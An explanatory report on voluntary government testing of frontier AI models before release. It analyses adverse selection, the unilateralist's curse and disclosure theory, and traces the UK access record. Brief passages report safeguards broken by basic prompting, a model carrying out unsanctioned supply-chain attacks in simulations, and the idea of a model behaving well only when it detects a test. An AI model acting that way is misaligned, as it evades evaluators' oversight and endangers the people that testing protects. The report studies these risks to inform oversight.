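# Adverse selection in voluntary government testing of frontier AI models before release

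## Government testing before release, and who decides to submit

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model by an outside body before the developer releases it. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government institutes do this testing, checking among other things whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Both institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Neither institute can order a developer to submit a model. Developers instead let the institutes test their models under voluntary access agreements, which they can decline or withdraw from.

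Developers also test their own models, and many publish the results in a system card, which describes a model's capabilities, risks and tests. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained why it thought this insufficient in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper. DSIT said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. It added that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company may be able to measure how much chemistry its model knows, but it will probably not know which missing piece of information is holding back a weapons programme.

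### The two institutes

The British institute was the first to gain public attention. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Three months later its chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), reported that it had hired 23 technical researchers, hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before deployment. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the government moved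 the institute from DSIT to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*).

The American body has changed its name more often. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of President Joe Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* presented the change as a turn from constraining the industry to strengthening American competitiveness. In late September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", which TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*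 described as a change of language only. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called CAISI when it announced its agreements of May 2026, and that is the relevant name for most of this history.

According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), the American centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre serves as industry's main point of contact in the federal government, establishes voluntary agreements with developers, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The British institute's founding paper, by contrast, gives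 it the role of informing regulation, though DSIT was explicit that the institute is not a regulator.

### What the evaluators look for

The American centre has the narrower list. Its mandate directs it to "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other covert behaviour. The British institute began with a wider agenda, which covered harms to society and the possibility that people might lose control of an autonomous system, and some of that has survived the change of name: in September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had sanctioned, in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software that the victim already trusts.)

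Both bodies also test safeguards, the refusals and filters that a developer adds to prevent misuse. Safeguards need a separate test because a model with dangerous knowledge may have strong or weak ones. In its first account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that users could immediately break the safeguards of the models then available with basic prompting, while more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. Those results are for 2023 models and are weak evidence about current safeguards, but they illustrate that safeguard tests measure how much effort an attacker needs.

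The same account listed four ways of testing. Automated question sets cover many topics in little depth and are useful mainly for comparing models. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, domain experts spend time probing a model's abilities and trying to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what a bad actor could already do with existing tools such as web search. In agent evaluations, testers give a model software tools and a longer task, and see how far it gets with little supervision.

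DualChem is a recent American example of the first method. The company Scale AI built this benchmark in partnership with the centre, and it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were right about half the time and the best about 67 per cent of the time. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, deliberately or by accident. The British institute keeps details of its methods confidential for a similar reason. As a result, outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding a given test was.

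Testing methods are not yet settled. In November 2026 the American centre was still asking for public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told AP that there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world, and that older methods miss serious mistakes along the way because they look only at the final result.

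### One test, from agreement to release

A government institute can test a developer's model before release only if the developer has agreed to it. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI reached such agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that declines to sign breaks no rule of either institute. The terms can also change after signing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI, the American institute, had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A presidential order of June 2026 added another voluntary review for some models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains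 hidden* reported that September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Signing a testing agreement does not settle which models the institute will test. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes agreements that "enable" evaluation of models before they are publicly available, but it does not state that a signatory must submit every model, or the final version of any model. In 2024 the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and chose models by their estimated risk, based on the computation used in training and the expected breadth of access. It has since conceded that training computation is an imperfect proxy and could miss systems that pose a risk. An untested release is therefore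 weak evidence that the developer refused testing, because the institute may have chosen not to test the model.

The developer also largely decides when testing happens. Companies often use a new model for their own research and engineering before releasing it, a stage known as internal deployment. A test a week before launch may count as pre-deployment testing even if the company has been using the model internally for months, and it leaves little time to fix any problems found. Earlier access is possible, since by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. The British institute has suggested that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals across a model's whole life. But an institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer supplies it, and few people outside the company may know that it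 exists.

The developer then decides what kind of access to give. NIST states that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. If evaluators put 100 hazardous requests to a model with its safeguards on and get five useful answers, the result fits a model that knows very little as well as it fits a highly capable one whose filters blocked the other 95. The evaluators can tell these apart only by testing with the safeguards off. A thief, or a user who had found a way around the filters, would also have the model without working safeguards.

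Specialists sort evaluators' access to a model into tiers. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lies somewhere between. A paper on secure third-party access from RUSI (2026), the London defence think tank, addresses the problem that more access increases security risk, since a valuable model may be leaked or stolen. According to a summary by Smart Thinking, the paper recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Developers can legitimately raise these concerns, but a developer that wants to limit evaluators' access can also use them as an excuse, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening.

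The evaluators then run their tests. In the United States, this may happen in classified settings, and specialists from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The United States and the United Kingdom have also run several tests jointly since signing a cooperation agreement in April 2024. The institute has more control over this stage than any other because it chooses the questions, attacks and experts, but it still works within the time and access the developer allows.

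Evaluators report their results to the developer. When they find a weakness in the safeguards, the British institute works with the company to strengthen them, and NIST describes its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it offered feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. The institute publishes only a selection of its results and holds back proprietary and security-related material. AP reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the US centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. When an institute publishes nothing about a test, readers of the system card have only the developer's account of what the government found.

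After testing, the developer alone decides whether to release the model. DSIT wrote in the British institute's founding paper that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The AI Security Institute has likewise said that companies are "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models. A developer may delay a launch because of a bad result, add a filter and launch on time, or change nothing. AP compared this with the car industry, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The voluntary agreements do not give an evaluator's findings comparable force.

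### What remains possible after release

A developer that declines testing before release may still have its model tested afterward. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can undo its release, and an institute can test it without the developer's agreement. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that reproduces parliamentary debates, a British minister said in February 2025 that Britain's institute would also test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

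Evaluators can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves, which gives them nearly everything they could want, but only once the public has the model too. A bad result can then warn network defenders and other governments, but nobody can recall the copies, so early access is most valuable for these models. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers and can still add a filter or withdraw the product after release. Without the developer's cooperation, however, evaluators see only what a paying customer sees, safeguards included, and face the puzzle of the five answers in a hundred. Cooperation therefore matters most for closed models.

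The British institute was meant to spare the country surprises, and how well any voluntary programme does that depends on which developers stay out. A developer might skip testing because its model is plainly behind the frontier and there is little to find. It might also skip testing because it underestimates its model's risks, in which case the institute misses the release it most needed to see.

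## How voluntary testing could miss the riskiest releases

A developer that underestimates its model's risks is more likely both to skip testing and to release the model. A harmful model could therefore be released even if a voluntary programme tested nearly every developer's models. Philosophers and economists have described several mechanisms that could produce this result and one that could prevent it.

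### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered actions that affect everyone but that any one of several people could take alone. Suppose these people all want what is best for everyone, and each estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the action goes ahead as soon as one person thinks it worthwhile, even if everyone else thinks it harmful. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the action's value, so the action happens too often, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

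"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, even though everyone else had held back.

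Suppose N actors are considering an action whose true value is V, where a negative V means that the action does more harm than good. Each actor estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. When V is negative, a single actor goes ahead by mistake with probability 1 − F(−V). All N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

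In the model, every actor is unselfish and as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The group still errs because the highest estimate of the action's value determines whether anyone acts. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to move further above it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when the action is irreversible. Releasing an open-weight model is harder to reverse than launching a closed one.

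The same structure appears in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the object was worth. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Armstrong (2016) also starts from it in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, uses "unilateralist's curse" differently, for developers that hurry because they fear a less careful rival. In that model, the developers most worried about catastrophe have the strongest incentive to race, provided they trust their own safeguards more than their rival's. A test that corrected these developers' risk estimates would not necessarily slow them down, because it would do little to reduce their fear of rivals.

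### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The most obvious approach is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is hard when they cannot identify one another or when the information is dangerous to spread, and they may still disagree after sharing everything.

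An actor who cannot consult the others can correct her own estimate. Sensible bidders bid less than they think an object is worth, because they know they will win mainly when they have overestimated it. Similarly, an actor can ask what the action is probably worth if she is the only one in favour of it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high her estimate should be before she acts, for a case in which the action's value is uncertain, with a mean of zero and the same spread as the errors in the estimates. With two actors, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

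The last approach is deference, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Each actor keeps her own opinion but follows a group decision, a law or a vote. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would avoid the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. In a more realistic example, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

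Pre-deployment testing is closest to sharing evidence, because an institute gives the developer new information and lets the developer decide whether to release the model. It is less demanding than conformity, since a developer whose model passes can release it whatever its rivals think.

That difference matters for the main objection to the principle. Universal conformity would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone happened to bring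 them closer to the right balance. For AI, the objection depends on whether some other force makes developers too slow to release. Lawsuits and reputation may do so at times, but competition pushes developers to release sooner. The objection is also stronger against telling developers to defer to their rivals than against telling them to find out more about their own models.

### Five developers and one test

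An example shows how the curse could affect testing. Suppose that five developers could each release a system whose true value to society is −1. Each developer estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0. The unit of value is the standard deviation of these errors, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. A developer releases its system if its estimate is above 0.

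A developer's error must exceed +1 for it to release, which happens with probability 15.9 per cent. The probability that all five hold back is 0.841 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.422, so at least one releases with probability 57.8 per cent. (With four developers the figure is 49.9 per cent, which Bostrom and colleagues round to the 50 per cent mark.)

Now suppose that a government institute offers a test that reveals the true value, and that developers do not release systems they learn are harmful. The second assumption is generous, because neither the American nor the British institute can stop a release. If all five developers take the test, no bad release occurs.

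But suppose that developers whose estimate is above +1 see no point in testing and release without it, while the rest test. A developer skips the test only if its error exceeds +2, which has a probability of 2.3 per cent. Even so, the probability that at least one of the five skips it is 10.9 per cent.

For comparison, suppose that the same 2.3 per cent skip the test for reasons unrelated to their estimates, such as a busy week. A bad release now requires a developer to skip the test and also have an estimate above 0. The probability of this is 0.0228 × 0.1587, or 0.36 per cent, for one developer. With five developers, the probability of at least one bad release is 1.8 per cent.

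| What developers do | Share of developers that test | Probability of at least one bad release |
|---|---|---|
| No test exists | 0% | 57.8% |
| All test | 100% | 0% |
| 2.3% skip at random | 97.7% | 1.8% |
| Those with an estimate above +1 skip | 97.7% | 10.9% |
| Those with an estimate above 0 skip | 84.1% | 57.8% |

Participation is 97.7 per cent in both the third and fourth rows, but a bad release is six times more likely when the most confident developers are the ones that skip. The participation rate is misleading because most of the developers that take the test would never have released the system anyway. Among those that would have released it, one in seven skips the test. In the last row, 84 per cent of developers take the test, but it stops no releases because every developer that would have released the system skips it.

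The +1 cut-off produces exactly as many bad releases as having no test and asking every developer to hold back unless its estimate exceeds +1. Bostrom and colleagues recommend roughly that much caution for a group of four. A perfect test that the boldest developers can skip therefore prevents about as many releases of this system as moderate caution by every developer. Unlike caution, the test does not also hold back good systems.

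These results depend heavily on the threshold above which developers skip the test. If they skip it above +0.5, 93.3 per cent still take it, but the probability of a bad release rises to 29.2 per cent. If they skip it only above +2, the probability falls to 0.7 per cent. Nobody has measured the threshold real developers use, so these numbers are illustrative rather than a forecast.

### How real releases differ from the example

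The unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues describe it, arises when several actors are considering the same action. AI developers release different models, with different abilities and safeguards, so the curse may not fit them exactly. It fits open-weight models fairly well, because the first developer to publish a model that gives real help with, say, a biological weapon makes that help available to everybody, and other developers' restraint cannot undo it. The fit is weaker for closed models, because one company's launch does not make its rivals' models public.

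This objection weakens the group effect but not the selection effect. A single developer with one harmful system releases it untested with probability 2.3 per cent if it skips the test out of overconfidence, and 0.36 per cent if it skips at random. The ratio is about the same as for five developers, because the same overconfidence leads a developer both to skip the test and to release the system. If the five developers each have a separate harmful system, the harms also add up. The expected number of bad releases is then 0.79 without a test, 0.11 when confident developers skip it and 0.02 when developers skip at random.

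The example also assumes that developers make independent errors. In practice they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the probability of a bad release falls from 57.8 to about 41 per cent without a test, and from 10.9 to about 8.4 per cent with a test that developers above +1 skip. If all five make exactly the same error, the two probabilities fall to 15.9 and 2.3 per cent. Random skipping would then give 1.7 per cent instead of 2.3, so it would hardly matter which developers skip.

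Correlated errors therefore weaken the argument, but a lasting bias shared by all developers would strengthen it. If competition, or enthusiasm for their own work, led every developer to overrate its system by half a unit on average, the probability of a bad release would be 84.2 per cent without a test and 29.2 per cent with a test that developers above +1 skip. Errors that happen to coincide are easy to confuse with a shared optimistic bias, because both make developers agree.

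Real tests are also imperfect. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and an AI system whose aims may differ from the evaluator's. If the system can tell a test from real use, it can behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Evaluators may also run out of time or lack the access they need.

Suppose the test misses one harmful system in five, and a developer whose system passes relies on its own estimate in deciding whether to release it. Even if all five developers take the test, the probability of a bad release is 14.9 per cent, higher than the 10.9 per cent for a perfect test that the most confident skip. If the most confident skip the imperfect test, the probability is 22.6 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent if the same share skip at random. So with a weaker test, it matters less who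 skips, and improving the test may do as much good as bringing in the last few developers. The calculation assumes that the test's misses are unrelated to the developer's own errors. If the institute and the developer make the same mistakes, the test will tend to miss the systems that the developer overrates, and will reduce the risk by less than these figures suggest.

### Adverse selection

Nobody is hiding anything in the unilateralist's curse, but a developer might also stay out of testing because it knows something bad about its model that the government does not. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of a voluntary arrangement to attract the wrong participants because the parties know or believe different things about their own risk.

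The standard account of adverse selection is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad cars. An owner learns over time how good his car is, but a buyer cannot tell. In Akerlof's example, used cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and one and a half times as much to buyers. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 want to sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same thing happens at any other price, because lowering the price leads the owners of the best remaining cars to withdraw them. No cars are sold, even though every sale could have left both sides better off.

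Insurance works in a similar way. As premiums rise, the people who still buy are increasingly sure they will need to claim, so the average customer becomes less healthy and premiums have to rise again. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. He quotes an insurance textbook's warning that adverse selection can appear whenever customers can choose whether to buy, how much cover to take, and whether to continue. Developers have much the same choices under a voluntary access agreement.

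An insurer worries that the riskiest people will join, because they could ruin it. A testing institute wants to see the risky cases, so it worries that the riskiest developers will stay away.

Advantageous selection is the opposite of adverse selection, in that those who most need the arrangement, or are most careful, are the ones who join. If the developers with the most dangerous models submit them, a testing institute sees the models it most needs to test. If the most careful developers join, this helps only to the extent that they also build the most dangerous models. Otherwise the institute spends its time on the developers least likely to make a mistake, and the careless ones do not take part.

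### Unravelling, and why it may fail

Economic theory also offers a reason to expect developers to disclose bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box containing between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may write a number on the box or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller writes nothing, buyers should conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

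Unravelling is the prediction that everyone with decent results will disclose them, because buyers read silence as bad news. Among AI developers it would work from the top down. The developer with the safest model would submit it for testing and publish the result. The developer with the next safest would then have to do the same to avoid being grouped with those below it, and so on until only the worst was silent. Buyers would infer that any developer that stayed out had something to hide, so no law would be needed to make developers take part.

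Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom stated that this requires communication to cost nothing and the buyer to notice when something is missing. One of the main subjects of *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of later research by Dranove and Jin (2010), is why sellers often do not disclose. Several of the conditions for full disclosure look doubtful in voluntary AI testing.

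People often don't notice when information is withheld, or don't treat it as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment with a simple disclosure game in which one player held information and another had to guess it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many of the guessers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. AI customers have a harder task than these guessers because they often do not know whether an institute asked to test a model or had no time for it.

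Tests also cost money, whereas Grossman assumed that checking a label is nearly free. Suppose that certifying the number of apples in a box costs the seller as much as ten apples are worth, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A seller with 20 apples is left with the value of ten after paying for the certificate. An unlabelled box would sell for the same amount if all the boxes with 20 apples or fewer stayed unlabelled, since they hold ten on average. Sellers with fewer than 20 therefore don't certify. Buyers can still infer that an unlabelled box holds relatively few apples, but they can no longer conclude that it is empty.

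For an AI developer, the drawbacks of testing include staff time, delay and security risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes what a developer exposes by giving deeper access. A developer can limit its exposure by giving evaluators only a general list of its safety mechanisms. If it also shares filter thresholds or the internal parameters of its safety classifiers, evaluators can test the safeguards much more precisely, but a leak would help attackers do the same. A developer might reasonably dislike that trade-off even if nothing is wrong with its model.

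Keeping results private weakens unravelling further, because a result seen only by the developer and the institute brings the developer neither public credit nor public embarrassment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers outside evaluators working inside AI companies, points out that private findings may make developers more willing to take part, but that they also remove the public pressure to fix serious concerns. An institute that promises confidentiality to attract developers therefore gives up much of the pressure that unravelling relies on.

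Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and found an outcome in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) argues that AI suppliers are in a similar position because they can promote good benchmark scores while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. A long system card may therefore contain plenty of true information but omit an important result.

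Customers may put little pressure on developers to be open about testing. Someone buying apples cares how many there are, but a company buying an AI model for its call centre would mostly not suffer if the same model helped a stranger attack a power grid, so it has little reason to pay less for an untested one. A developer therefore loses little by staying quiet unless customers, investors or governments penalise silence on behalf of the people at risk.

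Finally, unravelling can reveal only what the seller knows. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless has no known danger to disclose, however suspicious its customers are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the general point that developers can be transparent only about what they know, and gives this as a reason for independent assessment. Public pressure could still push an overconfident developer into taking a test, but because staying silent would harm it, not because it was hiding something.

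### Four reasons for staying out

Outsiders cannot easily tell why a developer stays out of testing, but the reason affects how much risk the untested models are likely to carry.

An honestly overconfident developer believes that its model is safe enough and sees little point in a test, which is the unilateralist's curse applied to testing. To establish that this happened, an investigator would want the developer's own risk estimate, written down before release, and a later independent test. If developers that stayed out had underestimated their models' risks by more than those that took part, overconfidence would be a good explanation. A developer's reaction to bad news would also be evidence, since one that was honestly mistaken should be surprised and try to fix the problem. A single bad surprise proves little, because even a careful developer with unbiased estimates will sometimes be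 wrong.

A developer might decline testing because it has seen worrying results and doesn't want anyone else to see them. The crucial evidence would be that the results came before the decision to decline, which internal documents, whistleblowers or a court case might show. It would be a weaker sign if a developer that usually submits its models withheld one, or dropped a test from its system card that earlier cards had included. Both could have innocent explanations, since the institute may have been busy or the old test may have become too easy to be useful.

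A developer may stay out of testing for practical or political reasons, whatever it believes about its model's risk. It might be unable to spare the engineers, fear a leak, distrust the current government or refuse to lose a month to a competitor. In that case, its decision should depend on the burdens and politics of taking part, not on how dangerous the model is. It would decline testing for weak models as well as strong ones, and change its mind when the terms or the government changed. Later tests should find its models no more dangerous, on average, than comparable models from developers that took part.

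A testing programme's rules can also exclude a developer that would have been willing to take part, for example by limiting eligibility to certain countries or kinds of model. Akerlof noticed something similar in group medical insurance, which people mostly got through their jobs. Since they generally had to be in adequate health to hold a job, insurance was least available to those who needed it most. Exclusion is the easiest of the four reasons to establish, because outsiders can check the eligibility rules and rejected applications if the government publishes them.

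A developer may skip testing because it is honestly overconfident about its model's safety or because it wants to conceal bad news. Both select on risk, because whether testing happens depends on the model's risk or the developer's view of it. Only honest overconfidence is the unilateralist's curse. Cost, politics and exclusion do not select on risk, so the models they keep out should be riskier only by coincidence, though that coincidence may be common. A company that cannot afford a government test may not be able to afford good safeguards either, and a rule that excludes foreign developers may exclude a very capable one. A model that goes untested for such a reason can do just as much damage, but the gap needs a different fix.

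A developer's reasons for declining testing can also overlap. It may object to the cost partly because it thinks the model is low-risk, and might pay for testing if it were worried. Public statements are poor evidence of a developer's reasons, because a developer with something to hide would also cite cost or security.

Evaluators could look for advantageous selection by running the same tests after release on models that government institutes had tested and on models from similar dates that they had not. If the models the institutes had tested were more dangerous, the programme would be reaching the right cases. If most of the dangerous models were ones the institutes had not tested, that would point to adverse selection, or to rules that excluded the wrong developers.

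Akerlof made this kind of comparison using American medical spending. In a 1956 survey, insured men aged 55 to 64 spent an average of $105 a year and uninsured men $66. Over 65, the insured spent $70 and the uninsured $80. He cautiously suggested that insurers had become particularly wary of older customers. The figures are also hard to interpret because insurance can itself change how much care people buy.

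Comparing tested and untested models at release may not show whether the riskiest ones went untested. If an institute finds a weakness and the developer fixes it, the tested model will look safer at release even if it was the most dangerous before testing. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing the models' capabilities with safeguards off, but for closed models they would need help from the developers that declined testing, which are the least likely to give it.

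## Promised and delivered access in the United Kingdom, 2023 to May 2026

Outsiders rarely see a developer's own estimate of its model's risk, but they can compare the access developers promised with the access they gave. Britain has the longest record of both, because its government sought access before it had an institute to do the testing. In June 2023 Sunak said at London Tech Week that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*.

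### The Bletchley agreement

Sunak went further at the Bletchley summit that November. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". Most listeners would have concluded that the companies had promised to hand over their models before launch.

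The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), published the same day, is weaker. It lists the industry participants as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Ten countries and the European Union also took part. China, which had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk, is not listed.

These participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They agreed that tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", and that developers were responsible for their own safety testing. But no company committed to giving any institute a model by a particular date.

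The governments also accepted a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations "for frontier AI models developed within their countries". Most of the companies developed their models in the United States, so under this wording an American institute had at least as good a claim to test them as a British one. The text still left other governments free to protect their own citizens, and the governments planned to share results.

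Whether the companies promised access before release therefore depends on whether one goes by Sunak's speech or the published statement. The companies may have told him more in private than they would put in writing. He also had an obvious reason to make the summit's results sound as firm as possible.

### Who had given access by spring 2024

In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, named the three in its newsletter as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind had given the British institute access before release. The newsletter highlighted Anthropic's Claude 3, which it called the most powerful language model then available to the public.

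"Three out of four" is an unreliable measure of compliance because nobody published a list of the companies that had made the promise. Sunak named three companies in June 2023, and Meta was not among them. The Bletchley statement lists ten participants, and Computer Weekly refers to four developers.

The report also doesn't establish that any developer refused access. A developer that had "yet to provide" access might have been negotiating terms. It might also have shared a model that was unreleased in April, in which case confidentiality would probably have stopped both sides from saying so. Hogarth's statement in February that the institute had begun testing before deployment is consistent with only one developer having cooperated, but it doesn't rule out others.

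Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with access. A spokesperson replied that the agreements companies had just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". The spokesperson did not address the missing access.

Two of the three developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, provided the promised access after a delay. The British and American institutes jointly tested their models before release in late 2024.

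### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more companies had joined by February 2025.

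Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Their promise on outside testing was much looser. They agreed to assess risks before deployment and consider the results of "internal and external evaluations as appropriate". As examples of external evaluators, they listed independent third parties, their "home governments", and other bodies that those governments thought appropriate.

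A footnote defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is the United States. The signatories did not promise Britain's institute access before release, though it could test their models if a company invited it or if the American government thought it an appropriate body. Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but the company that signed is American.

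The commitments did add a written promise of disclosure. In paragraph VIII, each signatory agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" were involved in assessing its models' risks. A company could satisfy this by announcing that no government had tested its model, but not by saying nothing. The paragraph sets no deadline for the explanation.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

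Compliance with paragraph VIII came into question after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Google claimed that the model beat rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

Reporters asked Google whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model. On 2 April a spokesperson replied that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations, but did not answer the question about the institutes. Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

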